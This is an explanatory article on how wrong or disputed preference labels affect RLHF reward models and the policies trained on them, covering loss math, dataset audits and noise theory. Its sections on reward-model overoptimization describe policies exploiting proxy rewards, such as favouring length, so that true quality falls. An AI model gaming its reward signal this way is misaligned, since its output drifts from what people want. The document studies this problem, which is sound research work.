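# How noise and quality in preference labels affect reward models and the policies trained on them

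## From a preference label to a trained policy

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator judged better. Developers of language models collect thousands of these labels, fit a reward model that scores responses, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. This process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the trained language model is the policy. Annotators make mistakes, rush and disagree, so some labels favor the worse response. How much the reward model improves with cleaner or more expert labels is a separate question from how much of that improvement carries over to the policy, because several steps of training lie between the two models.

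RLHF is now one part of the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as a component of this "post-training", alongside imitation of good example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists three sources of reward now in use: a program that verifies the response, a language model that grades it against a written rubric, and a preference reward model. Preference reward models remain attractive for open-ended tasks, where no program can verify the response and wrong labels are hardest to catch.

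### One pair, one label

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, which serves as the prompt, a twenty-year-old man asks for tips before his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach with someone he met at a festival. One model's summary, A, mentions the first date, the cycling and his nerves, and asks for tips. Another model's summary, B, mentions a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago, and asks what to bring and do. Both summaries omit details from the post. The researchers' criterion for a good summary was how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary. Suppose the annotator picks A because B leaves out that this is his first date.

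The new dataset entry contains the post, the two summaries, and the fact that A won. It doesn't record why A won or by how much, so a close call looks the same as an obvious one.

Some teams derive several preference labels from one ranking. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, describes having annotators rank four to nine responses to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. Those pairs are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to process each prompt's pairs together. One careless ranking can also put several wrong labels into the data.

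### Training the reward model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, with a small final layer that outputs a single number, the score r. To learn from pairs it needs a rule that connects two scores to a choice. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

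Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) gives the second form. Lambert points out that only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any probability.

Training then makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which the label favours A, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Suppose the half-trained reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that A wins is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the model scored the two equally, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. A difference of 3 would give a loss of 0.05. Each training step raises A's score relative to B's by an amount proportional to the probability the model gives to B winning, here 0.31.

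If the annotator clicks the wrong button, the label records B as the winner. With the same scores, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17, and the gradient on the scores has size 0.69 and points in the opposite direction. At this point in training, that is more than twice the size of the gradient from the correct label. The loss is the same whether the label is a mistake or reflects a real preference that the model didn't predict.

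The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that every response has one underlying score and that choices between responses with close scores are partly chance, so even an ideal annotator would sometimes pick the response with the lower score. Calling a label "wrong" therefore requires a reference judgement to compare it with, such as an expert's, a majority vote or a larger model's. The flip rate of a dataset is the share of its labels that disagree with the chosen reference.

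Researchers usually grade the finished reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher (as defined in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024). Random guessing gives 50%. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained on labels from four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for annotators in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the held-out group.

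The annotators agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, which helps explain why those figures look low. Errors in the held-out labels affect the measured accuracy. If a quarter of those labels are wrong, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly will show an accuracy of 75%. Accuracy also ignores margins, so a pair ranked correctly by a small difference in reward counts as much as one ranked correctly by a large difference.

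### Three routes from labels to a policy

The oldest of the routes in common use is reinforcement learning. The policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Stiennon and colleagues did not use the raw score. Their reward for a response y to a prompt x was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

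where π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become twenty times as likely as the starting model to produce summary A, and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20 = 0.3, and A's score of 1.2 shrinks to a reward of 0.9. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. It also keeps the policy near the sort of text the reward model met in training, where its scores deserve some trust.

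The algorithm for training the policy in 2020 was proximal policy optimization (PPO). Many current pipelines use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores a group of responses to one prompt, then makes those that score above the group's mean more likely and the rest less likely.

Best-of-n sampling does not change the language model's parameters. The model draws n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the top one. This procedure still counts as a policy because it changes which responses come out, and its divergence from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n. That is about 1.8 for n = 16 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000, so each further unit of divergence requires nearly three times as many samples. The method takes a lot of compute in daily use, but it is convenient for research because one can test a reward model without further training.

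The third route is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the first. Reinforcement learning with the KL penalty has a known best solution: the ideal policy gives each response its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, the equation gives the reward in terms of the policy, r = β log(π/π₀) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores, so the constant cancels, and the reward model loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

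loss = −log σ( β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)] ).

DPO gives the policy an implicit reward, β log(π/π₀), where π is the policy being trained and π₀ is the policy at the start. Suppose the label prefers A to B, and training has made A one and a half times as likely as at the start and B half as likely. With β = 0.1, A's implicit reward exceeds B's by 0.1 × log 3 = 0.11, and the loss is 0.64, down from 0.69. Because DPO trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model, a wrong label directly pushes the policy towards the worse response.

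These routes can be combined. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses online DPO, in which the current policy generates two new responses to each prompt, a reward model that outputs a verdict picks the better one, and a DPO step trains the policy on that pair.

However a policy is trained, it is usually measured by its win rate, the share of prompts on which its response is judged better than another policy's. Two equal policies score 50%. The win rate depends on the opponent and the judge, and both vary between papers. Ouyang and colleagues used human judges and, as the opponent, a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on example answers. Stiennon and colleagues compared their policies with summaries written by Reddit users. People preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on preferences 61% of the time, against 43% for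 a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. This was partly because the policies trained on preferences wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their results by about five points. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used the starting model as the opponent and a large reward model as the judge.

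### Two places to lose quality

In the beach example, the trained policy may write poor summaries for either of two reasons, which call for different remedies.

The label may be wrong because the annotator misread the post, clicked too fast, or tends to choose whatever sounds friendlier. Gao, Alon and Metzler estimate that 20 to 40% of preference labels in common use are wrong.

A reward model can also make mistakes even if every label in the dataset is correct. A few tens of thousands of pairs are not enough to determine what makes a summary good. If the better summaries in the sample happen to be longer, a reward model can fit every label by rewarding length, and then overrate a long, empty summary unlike any in its training data. This is an example of generalization error, which means the reward model's mistakes on new prompts and responses, including those it would make even if every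 training label were correct.

Policy training makes the second problem worse than a held-out test suggests. The test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, but training moves the policy towards responses the reward model scores highly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimized policy's responses.

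Expert annotators and AI-assisted judgement lower the flip rate, so paying for them can recover only the quality lost to wrong labels. If most of the policy's faults come from generalization error, the same money may help more if spent on more prompts, a larger reward model, or new comparisons of the policy's own responses.

With human labels, the two causes are hard to tell apart. Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether their largest policy-sized reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edit shortened the summary, the reward model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The reward model was biased towards longer summaries, but the experiment cannot show whether it learned this bias from annotators who shared it or developed it despite sound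 labels.

### The gold reward model method

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human annotators with a trained 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against a proxy, using reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

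The arrangement makes the flip rate zero by construction, so flipped labels can't be the cause of any shortfall in a proxy. A researcher can then reverse a known share of the labels and measure the added damage. The arrangement is also cheaper than collecting human votes, because estimating a small difference in quality takes a great many votes and a study of this kind needs hundreds of such estimates.

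The gold method is well suited to studying overoptimization, where pushing the proxy's score higher makes true quality worse. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen this effect with human judges, so it is not an artefact of the method. People liked the summaries more under light optimization but less under heavy optimization, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference. The gold method lets researchers trace how true quality, as measured by the gold score, changes throughout optimization. In the 2022 experiments, the KL penalty did not raise the gold score attainable at a given divergence and behaved much like stopping the training early, although the researchers warned that this result could depend on their settings.

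Researchers still use the method, now at larger scale. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For a noisy version, they sampled each label using the Bradley-Terry probability from the gold scores, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. They tested the proxies by best-of-n sampling and by reweighting a fixed pool of responses as an idealized stand-in for reinforcement learning. They left human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

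The method replaces human judges with a gold reward model. That model learned from human labels, including any errors in them, but the experiment treats its output as correct. Gao, Schulman and Hilton named this as their main limitation. The setup measures the gap between the proxy and the labels, but doesn't measure the gap between the labels and what people want, as when an annotator chooses an answer that only looks right. They also noted that reward models correlate with one another. A proxy that shares the gold model's errors will therefore look more accurate than it would to a human reader.

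The gap between a gold judge and human preferences can sometimes be measured. Raychev and colleagues trained their gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as preferred. The judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, so a proxy that copied it perfectly could still disagree with the votes on about one pair in five. They therefore present their results as relative to that judge, not as an independent measure of human taste.

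## Audits of preference datasets: how many labels are wrong or disputed

Researchers know which labels are wrong when a gold reward model supplies the correct ones, but the datasets that developers train on have no such reference. To audit these datasets, researchers compare the original labels with a second judge's, so the number they count as wrong depends as much on that judge as on the original annotators.

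### The datasets

Much of the research relies on a handful of public datasets.

| Dataset | Annotator | What the annotator judged | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summarization (TL;DR) | People | Pairs of summaries | 93,000 training pairs |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | People | Pairs of chatbot responses, for helpfulness or harmlessness | 161,000 training pairs |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Responses from many models, with numerical scores | About 64,000 prompts |
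| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | Helpfulness, type of harm and severity | More than 30,000 conversations |
| HelpSteer (Nvidia) | People | Single responses, on five attributes | About 37,000 responses |
| HelpSteer2 (Nvidia) | People | The same five attributes | About 10,000 pairs |

*RLTHF* (2025), a paper on targeted human feedback, gives the sizes of the first two. Shen and colleagues cite a lower count of 64,000 for the Reddit pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and the first HelpSteer.

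The Reddit and HH-RLHF annotators chose between two responses. In UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the annotator scored each response, and researchers label the higher-scoring response as preferred. One inaccurate score can therefore reverse several labels.

The datasets also differ in how hard the choices are. Anthropic drew both responses in an HH-RLHF pair from the same family of models, whereas UltraFeedback mixes many models. Shen and colleagues used embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) to measure how similar the two responses in each pair are, and found far more near-duplicates in HH-RLHF. Even careful annotators should disagree more often on such pairs.

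### From agreement to error

Shen and colleagues quote two agreement rates that recur in the literature, 76% for summarization and 73% among InstructGPT's annotators. In the original summarization paper, by Stiennon and colleagues, annotators agreed with the researchers, whose labels served as the reference, 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

It is tempting to read 73% agreement as 27% wrong labels. Suppose instead that every pair has one right answer and that two annotators each get a share e of the pairs wrong, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

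agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

An agreement rate of 73% then gives e = 16%, so a dataset with each pair labeled by one such annotator would have a flip rate of 16%.

The same agreement rate can also arise when there is no single right answer. If 84% of people would prefer one response in each pair and 16% the other, two careful annotators picked at random agree 73% of the time, and neither has made a mistake. The agreement rate therefore cannot distinguish annotator error from real differences in preference. It also doesn't reveal errors that annotators share. If both favour longer answers, they agree more often, even on pairs they both label wrongly.

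Gao and colleagues list 19 to 37% of human judgements on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, as noisy, along with 15 to 34% of GPT-4's judgements. Both ranges come from the 2023 paper in which Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench. They are wide because that paper measured agreement both with and without ties. Two people gave the same verdict 63% of the time when ties were included, and 81% of the time when only the pairs on which both named a winner counted. For GPT-4 and a person, the figures were 66% and 85%. Subtracting each figure from 100 gives the published ranges.

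The "noise" in MT-Bench is disagreement between two judges, with no expert answer to show which one was wrong. By the formula above, a 19% disagreement rate corresponds to an error rate of about 11%.

Other rows in the table by Gao and colleagues count a reward model as wrong whenever it disagrees with the human label. They list noise rates of 21 to 27% for reward models on Reddit summaries and 35% on WebGPT, a question-answering dataset. The authors' overall estimate that 20 to 40% of labels are wrong therefore mixes human disagreement with model errors.

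### Three audits of HH-RLHF

Researchers have scrutinized HH-RLHF the most. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 as a second judge of its labels. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) used three members of their lab. Pan and colleagues used a statistical classifier.

| Audit | Second judge | What it covered | Result |
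|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4, asked four times | 76,256 training pairs | 27% reversed |
| Yeh and colleagues | Majority of three researchers | 160 pairs | 25% reversed, 25% "both are bad" |
| Pan and colleagues | Classifier | 321,600 samples, probably single responses | 39% flagged |

Liu and colleagues called a label confirmed if GPT-4's choice matched it in at least three of the four attempts, and reversed if GPT-4's choice contradicted it in at least three. They accepted GPT-4's choice in both cases and kept those 72,652 pairs as the training part of a cleaned dataset, CHH-RLHF. They discarded the other 3,604 pairs: 2,368 on which GPT-4 split two against two, 634 in which the preferred response was toxic, 548 in which the two responses were identical, and 54 in which one response was empty. Only the pairs with identical or empty responses, less than 1% of the data, are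 defective regardless of who judges them.

Some of the 20,938 reversals may be wrong. The prompt always listed the originally preferred response first, and language models often favour an answer for its position. Asking four times in the same order doesn't cancel out this bias, which could have raised or lowered the number of reversals. The prompt also told GPT-4 to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally, although HH-RLHF has separate splits for the two. GPT-4 could therefore have reversed a sound harmlessness label because the other response was more helpful.

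Yeh and colleagues drew 80 pairs from each split and had three researchers judge them. The annotators could pick a winner or answer "both are good" or "both are bad". By their judgments, 25% of the labels were reversed, with a margin of error of about seven points either way because the sample is small. Although the annotators knew the dataset well, their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They gave three different answers on fewer than 5% of the pairs.

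The 39% comes from Cleanlab, an open-source program that compares each recorded label with a classifier's prediction and flags samples where the two strongly conflict. Pan and colleagues model the quality of single responses. Their 321,600 samples are almost exactly twice the number of training pairs in HH-RLHF, so each pair probably entered as two samples, one marked good and one marked bad. If so, the 39% doesn't measure how many preferences were recorded backwards. When a mediocre response beats a terrible one, the preference label is correct, but a classifier that sees the mediocre response alone may well predict "bad", which can lead Cleanlab to flag the sample.

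Cleanlab also flagged 48% of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which consists of Reddit replies. That is close to the share expected if the classifier had learned almost nothing about which replies won. It flagged only 6% of UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 gave the scores. A low share shows that a classifier can predict the labels, but it can predict a consistent bias as easily as good judgement. Pan and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their training method may fail when wrong labels follow a regular pattern.

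### When a model contradicts a label

Many cleaning methods score both responses in a pair with a reward model and look for pairs in which the rejected response scores higher. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of such methods, describes this as a sign that the label may be wrong.

When a model disagrees with a label, the label is more likely to be wrong if the model is more accurate. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong and the model judges 80% of pairs correctly, with mistakes independent of the annotators'. The model and the label then disagree on 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs, and the label is wrong in half of those. If the model is right 90% of the time, they disagree on 26% of pairs, and the label is wrong in about 70% of those.

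A reward model trained on the same labels is worse at finding systematic errors. If annotators favour long answers, the reward model learns to score long answers higher, so its scores match the labels that are wrong because of this bias.

Yeh and colleagues note that when GPT-4 judges two responses that differ only subtly, it can pick each about half the time over repeated trials. A single disagreement between GPT-4 and the label on such a pair is therefore very weak evidence that the label is wrong.

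### Slips, tastes, near-ties and bad pairs

Yeh and colleagues read their annotators' notes on the disputed pairs and sorted the causes into six groups: mislabelling, subjective questions, different criteria, different thresholds, harmful suggestions in both responses, and false or irrelevant content in both.

A slip is a label that the annotator would probably withdraw on a second look. In one HH-RLHF conversation, the user likes the idea of board games for a date and asks for other suggestions. The annotator preferred a response that is about board games again to one that suggests dancing, a hike or cooking together. More careful annotators would correct this label.

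Slips made up only 2% of the pairs on which the three researchers disagreed among themselves, but they could be more common among the other pairs. When the original annotator made an obvious mistake, all three researchers would usually spot it, and the pair would count as a reversal instead of a disagreement.

Differences in taste account for much more of the disagreement. Subjective questions made up 28% of those pairs and different criteria another 29%. In one pair, a user asks what else to do in San Diego. The preferred response suggests Legoland and the zoo, and the rejected one suggests shopping and craft beer. In another, a user wants a program that reads books aloud. One response asks about budget and format, and the other names a product straight away. An expert's label on such a pair isn't obviously better than anyone else's, and more information about the user, or about what the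 developer wants, would help more than expertise.

The largest group of disagreements, 37%, arose when annotators saw the same flaws but judged their severity differently. For example, a user new to a city asks how to meet people. One response offers to refer the user to a service, and the other recites sociological findings about friendship. A strict annotator calls both useless, while a lenient one finds the first slightly better. Labels on near-ties like this are close to random, but a wrong label does little harm when the two responses are almost equally good.

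The fourth problem is that both responses in a pair can be bad. In one HH-RLHF pair, a user asks whether to rob a neighbour's house late at night, and both responses discuss the plan. Annotators had no "both are bad" option, so they had to pick one, and a reward model trained on the pair learns to score one harmful response above the other. Among the pairs in which the researchers judged both responses bad, 39% contained harmful suggestions in both and 36% contained false or irrelevant content in both. Relabelling these pairs with the same options can't repair them; they need better responses or a label format that lets annotators reject both.

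### The dispute over whether disagreement is error

Researchers disagree about whether the second and third problems should count as noise. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) takes the traditional view that they should. Its method estimates how reliable each annotator is and infers a true label from the annotators' conflicting votes. This makes sense for slips, because a true label exists in those cases.

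Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Humans Help LLMs* that preference annotation typically has no true label, because annotators may legitimately want different things. In their model, a careful annotator's label is a random draw from the population's preferences, and a careless annotator's label is a coin flip. If 70% of people prefer A, a careful annotator can still pick B, though a majority vote would count that label as wrong. They therefore propose checking annotators against their own answers instead of an expert's, since the expert may just have different tastes.

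Both positions assume that a careful annotator has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

In two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100, some people gave very different ratings to the same item or a reworded version of it. In PRISM, which collects ratings of chatbot responses, one person saw the same reply to "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a rewording of the same request. Across three pairs of prompts treated as equivalent, 17% of the paired ratings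 differed by more than 30 points. This figure is limited evidence because it covers only three pairs, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

In their main result, filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. An appendix describes a simulation with panels of five annotators and a cut-off at 50. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half, and for 11 prompts when all five came from the less consistent half. Because using either half changed some verdicts, part of the effect probably comes from small panels and prompts close to the cut-off.

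The measure of inconsistency compares the spread of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread of their ratings over randomly chosen prompts. But a theme can include both mild and severe prompts, so a person who rates them differently may look inconsistent.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. This is harder to explain as random error, because the two averages should be about equal if inconsistency were only random scatter around a shared opinion. More annotators per prompt would not remove this kind of difference. However, PluriHarms contains ratings of single prompts, so the 18.6% does not directly measure flip rates in preference labels. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering by consistency would give a better reward model.

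### What an audit can establish

The natural way to tell a mistake from a stable preference is to show the same pair to the same person again, but public datasets rarely allow this. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which proposes an audit framework, these datasets contain the prompt, the responses, the label and often a timestamp, but don't reliably identify the annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets rarely have the same person rate the same output twice.

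For a new dataset, it would be cheap to have annotators label some items twice. In an example by Ghafouri and colleagues, five annotators each label 2,000 items at 50 cents an item, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to the original $5,000. Repeats expose careless and unstable answers, but they miss consistent habits, since an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "detailed" will give the same answer both times.

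To audit an existing dataset, researchers have to rely on an outside judge, and the rate of wrong or disputed labels they find applies only to that judge and its rules for ties and bad responses. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 and the three researchers each reversed about a quarter of the labels, but nobody has established how many of those reversals corrected mistakes and how many reflected different preferences.

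The rate varies within the dataset even when the judge and the rules stay the same. In the GPT-4 audit by Liu, Yi and colleagues, reversals made up 23% of the "helpful-base" test pairs and 42% of the "helpful-online" ones. They made up 21% of the "harmless-base" test pairs, but another 39% of those pairs had a toxic preferred response. A single noise rate for HH-RLHF would average over subsets that need different repairs, because some pairs need new labels and others need new responses.

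## Theory: what random and systematic label errors do to a reward model

The harm that label errors do to a reward model depends on where they fall as well as how many there are, so a developer can't predict it just from knowing that an audit reversed a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF. Training can average out errors that fall on pairs at random, though this takes more data. If the errors follow a pattern in the responses, the reward model learns that pattern, and more data only make it learn the pattern more precisely.

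### Random flips

Take a pair in which a careful annotator would choose A with probability p. Suppose that a misclick or a lapse of attention then reverses the label with probability e, whatever the two responses contain. The dataset records A as the winner if the annotator chose A and the label survived, or if the annotator chose B and the label flipped. The observed probability is therefore

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

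Subtracting one half from both sides gives q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). While e is below one half, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, so the response that most people prefer still gets most of the labels, but by a smaller margin. With p = 0.9 and e = 0.3, the observed probability is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66.

In this model, e is lower than the error rate an audit would measure, because a tenth of the labels on a 90:10 pair go against the majority even with no flips. If an audit found that 25% of the labels on such pairs go against the majority, e would be about 19%.

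Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two responses' rewards equals the log-odds of the preference, log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability that the first response is preferred. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows that when labels are noisy, DPO's implicit reward difference fits the log-odds of q, the probability that the label in the data favors the first response, not the log-odds of the clean preference probability p. The same holds for an ordinary reward model, because its loss has the same form.

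| True probability p | Observed probability q | True log-odds | Observed log-odds | Share of margin left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 37% |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 2.20 | 0.66 | 30% |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 18% |

Random label flips distort clear preferences the most. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that flipping labels at rate e shifts the probability DPO learns by 2e|p − ½|, where p is the true preference probability. At a 30% flip rate, the shift is 24 percentage points for a 90:10 pair and zero for a tie. The observed probability can't exceed 1 − e even when the choice is obvious, so at this flip rate the log-odds margin can't exceed 0.85 for any pair.

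Because the shrinkage is uneven, the flipped labels no longer fit the Bradley-Terry form exactly. Suppose people prefer A to B by 90:10, and B to C by 90:10. Adding the two margins of 2.20 gives 4.39, so about 99% should prefer A to C. If 30% of labels are flipped at random, the first two margins fall to 0.66 each. Their sum implies that A beats C in 79% of labels, but the actual figure is 70%. No three scores reproduce all three percentages. With equally many labels on each pair, the best fit keeps the order right and puts neighbours 0.50 apart. Compared with the margins in the flipped labels, this understates the gaps between neighbours and overstates the gap between A and C.

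Best-of-n sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the reward differences, so smaller differences act like a larger penalty coefficient β and keep the policy closer to its starting point. A developer can lower β to compensate, but no single value restores every difference.

Some label noise preserves the Bradley-Terry form. When Aouad and colleagues sampled labels from Bradley-Terry probabilities, the reversals fell mostly on close pairs, as the model predicts. Uniform flips, by contrast, reverse pairs with a clear winner as often as close ones.

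### How many extra labels random errors cost

With unlimited labels, then, random flips leave the ranking of any one pair intact. With a limited number, they make it harder to see. If n annotators vote on one pair, the lead to detect is (1 − 2e)(p − ½), and the standard error of the vote share is √[q(1 − q)/n], or about 1/(2√n) when the vote is close. Keeping the ratio of lead to standard error constant requires

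n(with flips) / n(clean) ≈ 1/(1 − 2e)².

| Flip rate | Labels needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 25 times |

By the figures in the table, replacing annotators who flip 30% of labels with experts who flip 10% is worth as much as collecting four times as many labels, so it saves money if an expert label costs less than four ordinary ones. Going from 10% to zero is worth only a 1.6-fold increase in labels.

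The approximation applies to weak preferences. In general the multiplier is q(1 − q)/[p(1 − p)(1 − 2e)²], which for a 90:10 preference and 30% flips is about 16 instead of 6.25. It is larger because clean votes on such a pair are nearly unanimous and flips make them much less so. However, a strong preference needs few clean labels, so the larger multiplier applies to a smaller number of labels.

A reward model usually has only one label per pair, so it must pool evidence across similar pairs. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor in that setting. It proves a bound on the policy's error proportional to √(d/n)/(1 − 2e), where d is the number of parameters, n the number of labels and e the flip rate. Reaching a fixed error therefore requires about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as it would with clean labels. The proof assumes that the learner knows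 the flip rate and uses a loss corrected for it. It also assumes that the policy is log-linear in fixed features of the text, and that the starting model's responses cover those features well. Large language models satisfy the last two assumptions only loosely.

That result is an upper bound, so it doesn't rule out a method that needs fewer labels. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) gives a lower bound for a setting where annotators flip their own labels at a known rate so that nobody can be sure what any one of them preferred. In terms of the flip rate e, the squared error of any estimator is at least proportional to (d/n)[1 + e²/(1 − 2e)²]. As e approaches one half, this lower bound grows at the same rate as the upper bound, so changing the loss cannot avoid that growth. Constant factors are loose in both results, so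 the multipliers in the table are rough guides.

Simulations are consistent with this. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) trained a small network on corrupted comparisons and tested it on uncorrupted ones. Noisier comparisons led to higher regret (the reward lost by relying on the learned function) and more variation between runs.

All of this assumes that label errors are independent, but annotators who share a vendor, a rulebook and a shift may make the same mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* illustrates the effect with a standard formula from survey sampling: if 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their 1,000 labels carry as much information as about 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is hypothetical, because nobody has measured this correlation among preference annotators.

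Averaging out flipped labels is also much easier than finding them. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) considers someone who knows the true reward exactly and must decide from a single label whether it was flipped, with even odds beforehand. If annotators prefer one response 90% of the time, even the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, because the label may record a genuine minority choice. The paper's guarantee of finding every flip among n pairs requires the reward difference in every pair to exceed log n. For 100,000 pairs, that is a difference of 11.5, which corresponds to a preference of about 99.999%.

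### Wrong labels in the test set

The same algebra governs evaluation. Suppose a reward model picks the truly better response in a share a of test pairs, and a share e of the test labels are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = (1 − e)a + e(1 − a) = e + (1 − 2e)a.

Even a perfect reward model has a measured accuracy of only 1 − e when a fraction e of the test labels are wrong. With 25% of labels wrong, raising true accuracy from 90% to 95% halves the model's mistakes but raises measured accuracy only from 70% to 72.5%. This smaller difference is also harder to distinguish from sampling error. Separating the two models by two standard errors, using a separate test set for each, takes about 220 pairs per model with clean labels and about 2,600 with the noisy ones.

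The formula can also be solved for true accuracy, but the result depends heavily on the label error rate e. The InstructGPT reward model had a measured accuracy of 72.4% on labels from annotators in its training groups. If every pair has one right answer, 73% agreement between annotators implies that 16% of labels are wrong, which would put the model's true accuracy at about 83%. If 25% were wrong, it would be about 95%. A developer who doesn't know the test set's error rate therefore can't tell whether the reward model has much room left to improve.

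Comparisons between models are safer because, under uniform flips, the formula always gives the more accurate model the higher measured score. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) similarly proves that when label errors depend only on the true class, the classifier with the highest accuracy on noisy labels also has the highest accuracy on clean ones. As Liang and colleagues point out, swapping the two responses in a preference pair swaps the class, so for preference pairs this kind of error reduces to uniform flips.

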